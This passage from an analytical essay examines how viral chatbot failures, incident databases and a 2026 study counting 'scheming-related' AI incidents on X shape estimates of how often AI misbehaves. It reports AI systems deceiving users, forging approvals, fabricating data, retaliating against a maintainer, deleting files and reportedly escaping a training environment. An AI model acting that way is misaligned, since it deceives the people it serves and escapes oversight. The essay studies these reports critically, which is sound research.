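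In relative terms, each negative word in a headline of average length (about 15 words) raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors clicked on the average headline 1.39% of the time, so one negative word would add about 32 clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared. That could matter to a website that depends on clicks, but it can't explain why some chatbot failures become famous and others don't.

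Sad words in headlines attracted clicks, fearful words reduced them, and angry words had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private. A headline that gets people to read about a chatbot failure may therefore not be the one that gets them to share it. Bad news in general seems to be shared more, as the title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* indicates, so press coverage can send a failure back into the feeds where it started.

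The Upworthy experiments show which headlines readers prefer for a given story, not which stories editors choose to run. Evidence about how editors cover chatbot failures is mostly anecdotal. Fortune, for example, led with the DPD chatbot's insults rather than the missing parcel. But newsrooms can find failures that would never have gone viral, as the Associated Press did with Google's mushroom advice.

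Journalists also sometimes present a count of reports as a failure rate. In March 2026, the press covered a study in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used posts on X to collect nearly 700 apparent cases of AI systems scheming or ignoring instructions. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, wrote that chatbots were disobeying commands "nearly five times as often" as in October. But the researchers had counted cases that people shared, and that count can rise even if the failure rate does not, because more people use chatbots or more users post about them.

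### Databases built from news

Public databases of AI incidents collect cases systematically, but they get most of those cases from the press. The AI Incident Database consists largely of news stories, including several about the Chevrolet chatbot. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which it describes as an "automated media discourse monitor". The monitor tracks mainstream media around the world every day, according to an OECD (2026) conference presentation. Both collections will therefore usually miss failures that no journalist writes about and overrepresent the types that journalists like to cover.

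The number of entries in the OECD monitor is hard to interpret, as its treatment of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience study shows. The monitor recorded the study as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (OECD, 2026). The entry lists 15 articles. Seven are from Greek outlets, and two of those have the same headline. The study therefore adds 1, 15 or nearly 700 to a total, depending on whether the total counts entries, articles or the cases the researchers collected. None of these figures measures how many times chatbots disobeyed their users in those months.

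The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. An AI system writes the labels and the reasons for them. All 15 articles were about the same study, but the system classed 14 as incidents because harm had already happened, and the other, from The Cool Down, as a hazard because it reported no direct harm. The label therefore depended on how each journalist had told the story.

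Laboratory research can also get its own entry in the OECD's monitor. *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) covers experiments in which models behaved deceptively, and the monitor classed it as a hazard on the basis of press coverage. The label is reasonable because the research had no reported victims, but anyone who adds up entries without separating out the hazards will count experiments together with harm to real people.

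Trends in the databases also partly follow the news. According to the monitor's front page, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share is more informative than the raw count because it accounts for growth in AI coverage, but it still compares incidents with the amount of news about AI, not with how much AI is used. The share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about investment and new products, even if chatbots failed just as often.

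These collections are still useful for looking up particular cases. They gather several accounts of the same event, which helps a reader spot details that one newspaper left out, and they keep copies of articles that might otherwise disappear. A well-documented entry can also show that a particular kind of failure has happened at least once.

### Viral successes

People share chatbots' successes too, as the ShareChat conversations suggest. Research on other subjects is mixed on whether negative posts are shared more. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got slightly more retweets when their language was negative, while positive language made no difference. But in *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, joyful tweets got 25.6% more retweets than tweets with no particular emotion.

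An impressive demonstration can mislead in the same way as a provoked failure. Suppose a chatbot completes a difficult task on 5% of attempts. Somebody who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to post, and viewers won't see the attempts that failed. The post proves that the chatbot can do the task, but a customer who buys the product because of it can expect the chatbot to fail at that task 19 times out of 20.

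AI companies can also pay to promote their successes. Milli and colleagues excluded advertisements from their audit, so it did not measure how far paid posts spread. Frightening posts can also be promotional, and two of the most viral Moltbook screenshots may have been.

Feeds are therefore probably biased towards whatever is striking, good or bad, and the two kinds of exaggeration don't cancel out. Suppose a chatbot does a competent job in 94% of conversations, makes a dull error in 5.98%, astonishes the user in 0.01% and alarms the user in another 0.01%. If only the astonishing and alarming conversations spread, and both spread equally easily, half the viral posts will show triumphs and half disasters, even though such conversations make up only 1 in 5,000.

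## How people judge frequency from the failures they have seen

A feed full of striking failures distorts public opinion only if readers use it to judge how often chatbots fail. They could instead discount what they see online or rely on their own conversations. Psychologists were studying how people estimate frequencies long before chatbots existed, often using lists of words or causes of death. Their results suggest that memorable cases can mislead people, but also that people's estimates don't simply follow news coverage.

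### The availability heuristic

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose first for most of them. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

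Another study resembles a social media feed more closely. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of them famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 99 of the listeners judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. A separate group tried to recall the names and remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Someone who judged only from the names they remembered would think the famous names made up 59% of the list, when they made up 49%.

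Each name occurred only once, so the error came from memory alone. Viral chatbot failures distort people's estimates further because feeds show them more often than dull failures.

Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect for things that seem to belong together. They played 68 people a recording of word pairs, some related (knife and fork) and some not (head and fork). The listeners judged that the related pairs had come up more often, although both kinds were equally frequent. A century of science fiction has linked machines with threats, but not with mistakes such as wrong dates, so this effect might also make chatbot threats seem more common than they are. That is a guess, since the study used only ordinary words.

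### Judged and actual causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death in the United States. In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes and said which killed more people. Strokes caused 85% more deaths than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

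In a later experiment, students estimated the number of deaths a year from each cause. The table shows results for 39 students who had first learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. "Trend" is the estimate that a curve fitted to all the answers predicts for a cause of that frequency. The last column gives the number of deaths that a local Oregon newspaper reported over 184 days in 1975.

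| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by trend | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 | 36 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 | 278 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 | 12 |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses.)

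The students made two separate errors. They overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. They also tended to give sensational causes higher estimates than other causes that were about as common. The students guessed less than half the true number of homicides, so this second result does not show that the public overestimates homicide, as people often claim. Their homicide estimate was high only compared with their even lower estimates for less sensational causes.

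The first error, the tendency to guess too high for anything very rare, matters for chatbots because it doesn't require biased coverage. The newspaper reported no deaths from botulism, which killed about two Americans a year, yet the students' average estimate was 379. If a survey found that people greatly overestimate how often chatbots threaten their users, that alone wouldn't show that viral screenshots were responsible.

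### Newspaper coverage

Newspapers covered deaths unevenly. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the Oregon newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides. In a companion study published in 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared coverage with actual deaths. According to a passage quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they found about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. By Lichtenstein and colleagues' figures, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide did.

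The imbalance has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* compares recent American deaths from about 14 causes with media coverage of those causes. Homicide accounted for less than 1% of the deaths but 43% of the coverage, and cancer for 27% of the deaths but 4% of the coverage. Media Bias Detector's *Death in the News* also found that major American newspapers covered sensational risks far more than chronic illnesses between 1999 and 2020.

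In the 1978 study, causes of death that appeared more often in the newspaper tended to get estimates above the trend. The correlation was 0.59 among the students in the table and 0.56 in a second group. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the high estimates. A tornado is frightening and easy to picture, which could explain both why editors print stories about it and why students remember it. Editors may also choose stories about dangers that already worry their readers. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that some of the students' errors may have come from their own lives, because young people are more likely to know someone who died in a car crash than someone who died of a stroke.

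Warning people about the bias didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students 19 pairs of causes that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. They told 29 of the students how publicity and memorable details could distort such judgments. On average, 53.8% of these students got closer to the truth on each pair, compared with 52.4% of those who got no explanation. A reader who knows that feeds favour outrageous screenshots may therefore still be unable to correct for it, because they know the direction of the bias but not its size.

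### Biased news, but perhaps not biased readers

The 1978 study became a standard example of the news distorting people's sense of risk, but its central claim has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data and two later studies of the same causes of death, one with 45 participants in Germany and one with 85 in Switzerland. Pachur classed 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and compared how each ranked in media coverage, in people's estimates and in reality.

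Dramatic causes ranked too high in media coverage in all three studies, although the German evidence was weak on one of the two measures of drama. People's estimates showed the same bias only in the original study. The combined evidence from those estimates favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about 7 to 1.

The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in all three studies. Once Pachur controlled for this number and for the actual death rates, the combined data favoured no link between media coverage and estimates by about 6 to 1. So people may still judge by the examples that come to mind, but give more weight to those from their own lives. This would be sensible, because the cases people recalled from their social circles matched the actual ranking somewhat better than media coverage did.

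The reanalysis is the better guide to whether news coverage distorts estimates of frequency, because it tests statistically what the original study mostly judged by eye. However, the three studies are small, and comparing ranks can miss large errors in the numbers themselves. Pachur also notes that the media may affect how much people worry about a risk, even if coverage doesn't affect their estimates of how often it happens. For example, someone could know that chatbots rarely threaten anyone and still find one threat alarming enough to stop using them.

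It is also unclear whether people can discount chatbot screenshots as easily as news of distant deaths. Readers have to remember that a case came from the media to give it less weight. Friends often reshare screenshots, so a stranger's conversation can later feel like something that happened to somebody the reader knows. Pachur suggests studying whether people adjust better when they can clearly trace an example's source. If they do, social media may mislead people in a way that the newspapers in these studies did not.

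### Availability cascades

Readers also see how other people react to a failure. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can grow through repetition. The more often people hear it, the more plausible it seems, which leads to further repetition.

Kuran and Sunstein give two reasons why people join an availability cascade. The informational reason is that people who lack direct knowledge learn from what others appear to believe. The reputational reason is that people adjust what they say in public to stay on good terms with those around them. Some activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, try to start these cascades to advance an agenda.

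The alarm over Moltbook fits parts of this account. Most people had no way to check whether the agents were planning secret communication, so it was reasonable for them to take notice when experts and newspapers seemed alarmed. But many of those reactions traced back to a few screenshots, and repetition made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

Counting each repost of a screenshot as new evidence can make a reader far too confident. Suppose a screenshot is 1.5 times as likely to appear if agents are plotting as if they aren't. A reader who thought plotting was 50% likely should move to 60% after seeing it. If the reader then sees 20 reposts and treats each as new evidence, the combined likelihood ratio becomes 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the reader ends up 99.97% sure. The reposts should leave the reader at 60%, unless the people who reposted the screenshot had checked something first.

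Moltbook may have had availability entrepreneurs too. The marketers linked to two of the viral screenshots stood to gain if people believed that agents wanted private messaging apps, but that motive doesn't prove they ran a campaign.

There is less evidence for the reputational part. Showing it would require comparing what people said about Moltbook in public with what they believed in private. In the headline experiments by McLoughlin and colleagues, people were willing to share outrageous headlines whether or not they were true, which at least shows that what people share can differ from what they believe. If something similar happened with Moltbook, readers who took each repost as sincere belief were learning from people who may not have believed the story.

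Scepticism can also cascade. Someone who heard only the most exaggerated debunking of Moltbook would have been about as badly informed as someone who heard only the original alarm.

Cascades can also spread true and useful beliefs, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that some benefit society. To limit the harm from the others, they proposed giving civil servants more protection from public pressure and creating a scientific database of risks that anyone could consult. Existing databases of AI incidents can't serve as such a database, because a reader who uses one to check a claim spread by a cascade may find headlines from the same cascade.

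### From one chatbot to all of them

People can also generalize too far from one product to another. How far they should generalize depends on what caused the failure. Most models once miscounted the letters in "strawberry" for much the same reason, so anyone who saw one fail was right to expect the others to fail too. But Google's glue advice is weak evidence about a chatbot that doesn't search the web. If a system update really caused DPD's chatbot to swear, that failure is weak evidence even about other chatbots that run on the same model.

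A screenshot rarely shows what caused the failure. It usually shows a brand name, but two products with different names may run on the same model, and one name may cover several models over a few months. Readers can therefore only guess from a screenshot whether the failure is common to AI in general or limited to one company's products.

### What regular users learn from experience

Regular users can judge the frequency of common, obvious failures better from their own conversations than from their social media feeds. After a few hundred conversations, they should have a fair idea of how often a chatbot misunderstands a request or writes code that doesn't run.

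Users learn much less about errors they don't notice. Suppose a chatbot makes a dull error in 5% of conversations and a user notices half of them. Over 1,000 conversations, the user counts 25 of the 50 errors and concludes that the rate is 2.5%. A user who asks mostly about law or medicine might notice one error in ten and conclude that it is 0.5%. More conversations would make these users more confident in their estimates but no more accurate.

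Personal experience is also almost no help in estimating how often very rare failures happen. The earlier disagreement was over whether hostile outbursts occur in 1 conversation in 10 million or 1 in 100,000. A user who has had 1,000 conversations has a 99.99% chance of never having seen one at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher rate. Never having seen an outburst therefore gives this user almost no reason to prefer either figure.

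A user can learn more from friends' experiences. If the user knows 100 people who have each had 1,000 conversations, the chance that none of them has seen an outburst is 99% at the lower rate but only 37% at the higher one. Hearing of no cases would then favour the lower rate by about 2.7 to 1, assuming friends would mention any outburst they saw. The user can also roughly estimate how many conversations their friends have had, which they can't do for the people whose posts appear in a feed. People who don't use chatbots, and whose friends don't either, must rely on what they see online.

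The effect of experience on trust in chatbots would be hard to measure by comparing users with non-users. Use may increase trust, but people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them, and those who have had a bad experience may stop using them. Users could also trust chatbots more because they have missed some of the errors.

### How to test the effect of viral failures

The studies of names, words and deaths did not involve chatbots, so applying their findings to viral screenshots is an inference. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to see viral failures, a random sample of ordinary conversations, or neither. Participants would then estimate how many conversations in a million contain a particular failure. If viral screenshots distort people's sense of frequency, the group that saw them should give estimates further from the measured rate than the group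 that saw neither. Showing some participants one screenshot and others several reposts of it would test whether people mistake repetition for new evidence.

The survey would need careful wording because example figures can shift people's estimates. Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students, as a guide, that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths, and told another that electrocution caused 1,000. The first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death. A survey that gave "one conversation in a thousand" as an example would probably get higher answers than one that gave "one in a million", so differences between the experiment's groups would be more trustworthy than the estimates. The experiment should also measure worry separately, because a viral failure could frighten people without changing their estimates.

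## Counting incidents from posts on X

Readers can't tell how often chatbots misbehave from the posts they happen to remember, but researchers could collect such posts systematically and count them. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is the most direct attempt to do this. The three researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose count of nearly 700 cases on X made the news in March 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

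They were looking for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, and called the whole collection "scheming-related". This includes agents that openly ignore an instruction.

Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests, such as one in which Claude threatened a fictional engineer. According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, the AI Security Institute had complained in a paper that some claims about scheming relied on anecdotes. Posts by real users describe behavior outside artificial tests, but each post is still an anecdote.

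### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, included an image or a share link, and contained a term from at least one of two lists. The first list covered misbehaviour, with 175 basic terms and many variations, from technical terms such as "reward hacking" to everyday words such as "lie", "delete" and "problem". The second covered reactions, including "holy crap", "terrifying", "Skynet" and a skull emoji.

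Posts from shocked users could therefore enter the data in an additional way. A screenshot posted with the words "Copilot skipped two of the steps I listed" would probably have matched neither list.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed a quick screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% |
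| Separate incidents | 698 | 78% |

A cheap language model screened the posts, with instructions to keep a post if in doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9. Jokes, advertisements, user-provoked failures and ordinary mistakes were supposed to get 0 or 1. A score of 3 or 4 meant an innocent explanation was still plausible. A 5 required the post to include clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than innocent ones, though the evidence could be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 required evidence that would concern a sceptical expert.

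Many of the 895 posts described the same events. Software first grouped posts with similar descriptions, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A closer review of the larger groups corrected some of the results. The researchers call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 among their software as the tool for it. The most famous case, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring commands to stop, accounted for 112 of the posts.

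The merging also produced some errors. Five posts about Replit, a company whose AI agent writes software, were counted as five incidents. By the researchers' own descriptions, two posts were about one deleted database, two were about one wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion seems to be one the press covered in July 2025, three months before the study period. Conversely, 11 posts about Claude deleting a home directory were counted as one incident, although they spanned 90 days. Such errors probably change the total only slightly.

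A bigger weakness is that nearly every incident rests on a single post. Merging posts about the same incident removed 197 posts, 152 of them about nine much-discussed incidents. The other 45 duplicates can belong to at most 45 other incidents, so at least 644 of the 698 incidents (92%) are based on only one post.

### What the incidents look like

Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three-quarters) scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The scores mainly measure the strength of the evidence, although the higher ones also require more serious behaviour. Claude rated harm on a separate scale.

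The incident that scored 8 concerned matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to the code, and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh published his own account, and the agent's owner later shared the instructions the agent had been running on. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say the instructions were not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour.

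This case is much better documented than most, because the target wrote about it under his own name and the owner came forward. If the owner shared everything, it shows that an agent can retaliate against somebody without being explicitly told to. But Shambaugh was a stranger who had got in the agent's way, so this isn't an example of an AI turning on its user.

In other incidents, chatbots came closer to acting against the user. Claude wrote itself a message approving the deployment of a website, deployed it, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. Gemini mentioned software that a user had worked with, and when the user asked how it knew, it said it had only made a logical guess. Its written reasoning showed a plan to hide that the information came from stored personal data. The researchers warn that such reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer, so they trust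 incidents more when the evidence is an action the AI took.

Several cases also rely on a confession from the AI. One AI admitted making up the results of a financial test "to sound authoritative", and another said it had faked data "so you'd stop being angry". If the screenshots are genuine, they are real evidence of the false results but much weaker evidence of the motives, because a chatbot will often go along with an accusation and supply a reason that fits.

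The most damaging incidents are among the weakest evidence of scheming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Google's Antigravity erased a user's entire D: drive after the user asked it to clear a cache. An agent managing a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 to a stranger who had asked for far less. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that poor understanding could explain cases like these better than a hidden goal. They found no catastrophic incidents, and in most cases the harm was minor or easy to repair.

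### How many could be false alarms

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts, which they picked to include examples of each behaviour and posts that showed none. Two experts scored the same posts. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and their consensus.

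That is a respectable result, but it slightly overstates Claude's performance. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, which is easier to agree with than either expert's score alone because averaging removes some of each person's quirks. The researchers also used these 52 posts to choose Claude from nine models, and a model chosen this way tends to do somewhat worse on new material.

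The main difficulty is that genuine cases are so rare among the screened posts that even a tiny error rate could noticeably inflate the count. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, it would have produced about 367 false incidents, over half of the total. An error rate of 0.02% would have produced only about 37.

A test on 52 posts can't tell these two rates apart. When a classifier raises no false alarms in n attempts, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. Even if all 52 posts had been irrelevant and Claude had rejected every one, a rate of almost 6% would still have been possible. Claude gave only 0.49% of the screened posts a 5 or more, so the true rate can't be much above that. The test is therefore compatible with anywhere from hardly any to most of the 895 posts being false alarms. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% would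 take about 1,500 irrelevant posts, all correctly rejected.

Having people examine 100 of the 895 posts, picked at random, would be easier and would give the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points. The researchers read many incidents themselves, but they concentrated on those with high scores or behaviours of special interest, so the share can't be estimated from their reading.

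Shaffer Shane and colleagues also took precautions against false alarms. They instructed Claude to choose the lower of two scores when uncertain, to assume an ordinary error if in doubt, and to mark down posts with missing context. They also removed laboratory experiments, though they say this step was imperfect. These precautions must have kept out many bad posts, but Claude could judge only what each post showed. It could not see a user's saved instructions or earlier attempts, or detect text that someone had edited in a browser before taking the screenshot. The researchers accept that some reports may be fake and recommend giving priority to share links in future.

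According to the study, the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than its count. Many users don't post about strange behaviour, some don't recognize it, and professional developers often can't publish their employers' work. The study also covered only X. This argument is convincing, because it is hard to believe that every such failure in five months was posted there in a form the search could find. But the missed incidents don't make the counted ones more reliable, and they leave the failure rate unknown.

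### What the fivefold rise could mean

In the study's most quoted result, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last 32 days (319) as in the first 32 (65). Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the screening grew by a factor of only 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and the number of posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of about 1.3.

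Like the number of viral cases, the number of incidents found is roughly use times the failure rate times the chance of a post. Many combinations of changes in these three would produce the same trend:

| Use of AI | Chance of a post | Failure rate | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |
| × 2 | × 1.23 | × 2 | × 4.9 |
| × 3 | × 1.63 | Unchanged | × 4.9 |
| × 6 | × 1.63 | × 0.5 | × 4.9 |

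The combinations are invented, but none is absurd for AI agents in those months. In the last row, the agents misbehave half as often per task as they did at the start. The researchers say they lack a denominator, and that greater use, more capable models, changes in reporting or a greater tendency to misbehave could each have contributed to the increase.

Their comparison with other posts rules out the simple explanation that people were just posting more about AI's faults in general, but it accounts less well for the growth of agents. Many of the published incidents involve agents that can delete files or publish code, and a surge in their use could produce many more incidents without much affecting the number of people who call AI terrifying. OpenClaw, which was behind both the email and matplotlib cases, came out in November 2025, so it could have contributed little or nothing to the first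 month.

The researchers calculated that a difference as large as the one between the first and last months would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The rise also remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the daily numbers of screened and negative posts. These results are good evidence that the count really increased, but they don't show whether agents had changed or people had started using and reporting them differently.

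False alarms can't explain the trend unless they became more common per post. Suppose Claude wrongly flagged a steady 0.1% of the posts it screened. About 31 of the incidents counted in the first month and 53 in the last would be false alarms, leaving 34 and 266 genuine ones, a nearly eightfold rise. But the false-alarm rate could have increased if more people posted confusing screenshots of agents at work.

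The centre has kept counting through what it calls the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. In the 30 days to 7 August there were 338, or 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The rate had roughly halved from that peak to 5.3 a day in June, then nearly doubled in July.

AI systems probably did not become half as likely to misbehave in the spring and then twice as likely in July. Publicity may explain part of the July rise. That month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment and attacked the software repository Hugging Face, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*. Users who had read about rogue agents had more reason to post about their own. They may also have been giving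 agents more work.

The rise in incidents still matters. If agents delete five times as many people's files because five times as many people use agents, the extra victims still lose their files. Planning help for victims requires the number of incidents, but judging whether newer models are less trustworthy requires the rate.

### What the press reported

Like Common Dreams, other outlets turned a count of posts into a statement about how AI behaves. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) described a fivefold increase in misconduct, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the centre had found such misalignment to be widespread. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that posted transcripts alone can't establish how often a behaviour occurs across all use.

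Some details also changed in news coverage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* put the number of transcripts at over 18,000, about a tenth of the real figure. Briefly's *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says* reproduces a passage in which an agent called Rathbun tried to shame "its human controller". Rathbun is apparently the matplotlib agent, whose target was a stranger who never controlled it, so the passage wrongly presents the attack as a rebellion against a user.

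The researchers are partly to blame. In their abstract, they call all 183,420 screened posts "transcripts", although the search required only an image or a share link and the screening let through borderline posts. In one heading, they write that people are reporting scheming "at increasing rates", which is easy to misread as a claim about the failure rate. They state the limitations clearly, but only after the striking numbers.

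Coverage of the later figures was mixed. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, refers to "worsening deception and misalignment". By contrast, Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that most of the year's cases came from software developers and that someone had to notice, recognize and post each one. Știrile ProTV also warns that the data are partial.

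The phrase "loss of control" may mislead readers. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory applies it to any case with clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour, which is much the same standard as in the original study. One example is an OpenClaw agent in Australia that, without its user's knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that the user could have the place. The stranger had a fair complaint, but few people would expect "loss of control" to include a case like this.

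### Lessons from drug side effects

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with the Yellow Card scheme, which lets British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators can't be sure each report is right, but they still learn from the reports as a whole. This is a good comparison, and drug safety researchers have long experience with how voluntary reports mislead.

*Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use and increased* gives an estimate that systems like FAERS, the American database of side-effect reports, receive only about 6% of cases. It also quotes an earlier description of a FAERS report as "a story, sometimes only a rumor", though many reports together can reflect reality.

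Publicity changes the share of cases that people report. If the share were always 6%, the reports would still show trends correctly. Researchers call this effect of publicity notoriety bias, and it can spread to similar products. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of statins, a group of cholesterol drugs. After one statin, cerivastatin, was withdrawn, reports of severe muscle damage could rise for the others. Similarly, a famous case of Claude deleting files could prompt more posts about other agents deleting files.

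Reports about new drugs also tend to surge and then fade, which is known as the Weber effect. Something similar could have happened with the agents on X, several of which were only weeks or months old. However, according to the same guide to disproportionality analyses, recent studies have found that notoriety bias is less of a problem for detecting new side effects than people once thought. That is encouraging for using the X posts to discover new kinds of failure, but less so for using them to measure a trend.

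*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compared voluntary reports with more systematic data from a study of patients in hospital emergency departments. Both sources often pointed to drugs with well-known dangers, such as those that prevent blood clots. The voluntary reports also frequently involved drugs that were new or in the news, so they were a reasonable guide to some risks but gave a distorted picture of others.

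Drug-safety specialists therefore use voluntary reports mainly to find unexpected problems that need investigation. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* notes that reporting biases limit the use of these reports for estimating how common a reaction is. Several of the specialists' methods for dealing with these biases would also work for AI.

The most valuable addition would be a measure of use, such as the number of prescriptions for a medicine. Companies could publish how many tasks each of their AI agents carried out each month. If 65 incidents came from 10 million tasks and 319 from 50 million, reports per million tasks would have fallen slightly, from 6.5 to 6.4. This comparison would account for growth in use, though changes in reporting could still distort it.

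Without usage figures, researchers can compare categories of report. They often calculate a reporting odds ratio, which shows whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large part of the reports about a product:

reporting odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

Here a is the number of reports that one agent deleted files, and b is the number of reports about its other failures. The corresponding numbers for all other agents are c and d. Suppose a is 80, b is 320, c is 100 and d is 1,900. The ratio is 4.75, so deletions make up a much larger share of reports about this agent than of reports about the others.

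If the agent had three times as many users, or its users became three times as likely to post about any failure, a and b would both triple and the ratio would stay the same. Publicity about only its deletions would still inflate the ratio, so the guide to disproportionality analyses suggests comparing reports from before and after such publicity. The ratio can also be too low. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a masking effect, in which researchers underestimate certain side effects because of their association with other drugs. Similarly, many posts about deletions by other agents would raise c and make this agent's deletions look less unusual. Even a high ratio would not show how often the agent deletes files.

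Contacting the people who posted would do more to establish what happened. Researchers could ask a random sample of them for the full conversation, any saved instructions and the agent's own records. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention this as a possible further safeguard, and the matplotlib case shows how much an owner's instructions can add. Some people wouldn't reply, and those who posted fakes would presumably be the least willing to share their records, so researchers would need to report how many refused.

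Two independent collections could also help to estimate how many incidents both have missed. If the first contains n₁ incidents, the second contains n₂ and m appear in both, the estimated total is:

n₁ × n₂ / m

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organization that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. If 11 of those were also among the 698 incidents from X, the X search would seem to have caught about a quarter of such incidents, and the total would be roughly 2,800.

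The 11 is invented. The method works only if both lists cover the same period and the same kind of incident, and if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous cases like matplotlib probably don't meet that last condition, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The X observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July, but some of them concern much older events, so a researcher who matched the two collections by date of entry would underestimate their overlap.

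## What systematic samples of chatbot use find

The searches of X started from complaints, so they could not give a failure rate. To measure that rate, researchers have to start from a defined set of conversations and look for failures in all of them, whether or not anybody complained. Potts and Sudhof did this with old ChatGPT conversations. The companies that run current chatbots hold nearly all the conversations with them, so most of the newer figures come from those companies.

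### Ordinary errors

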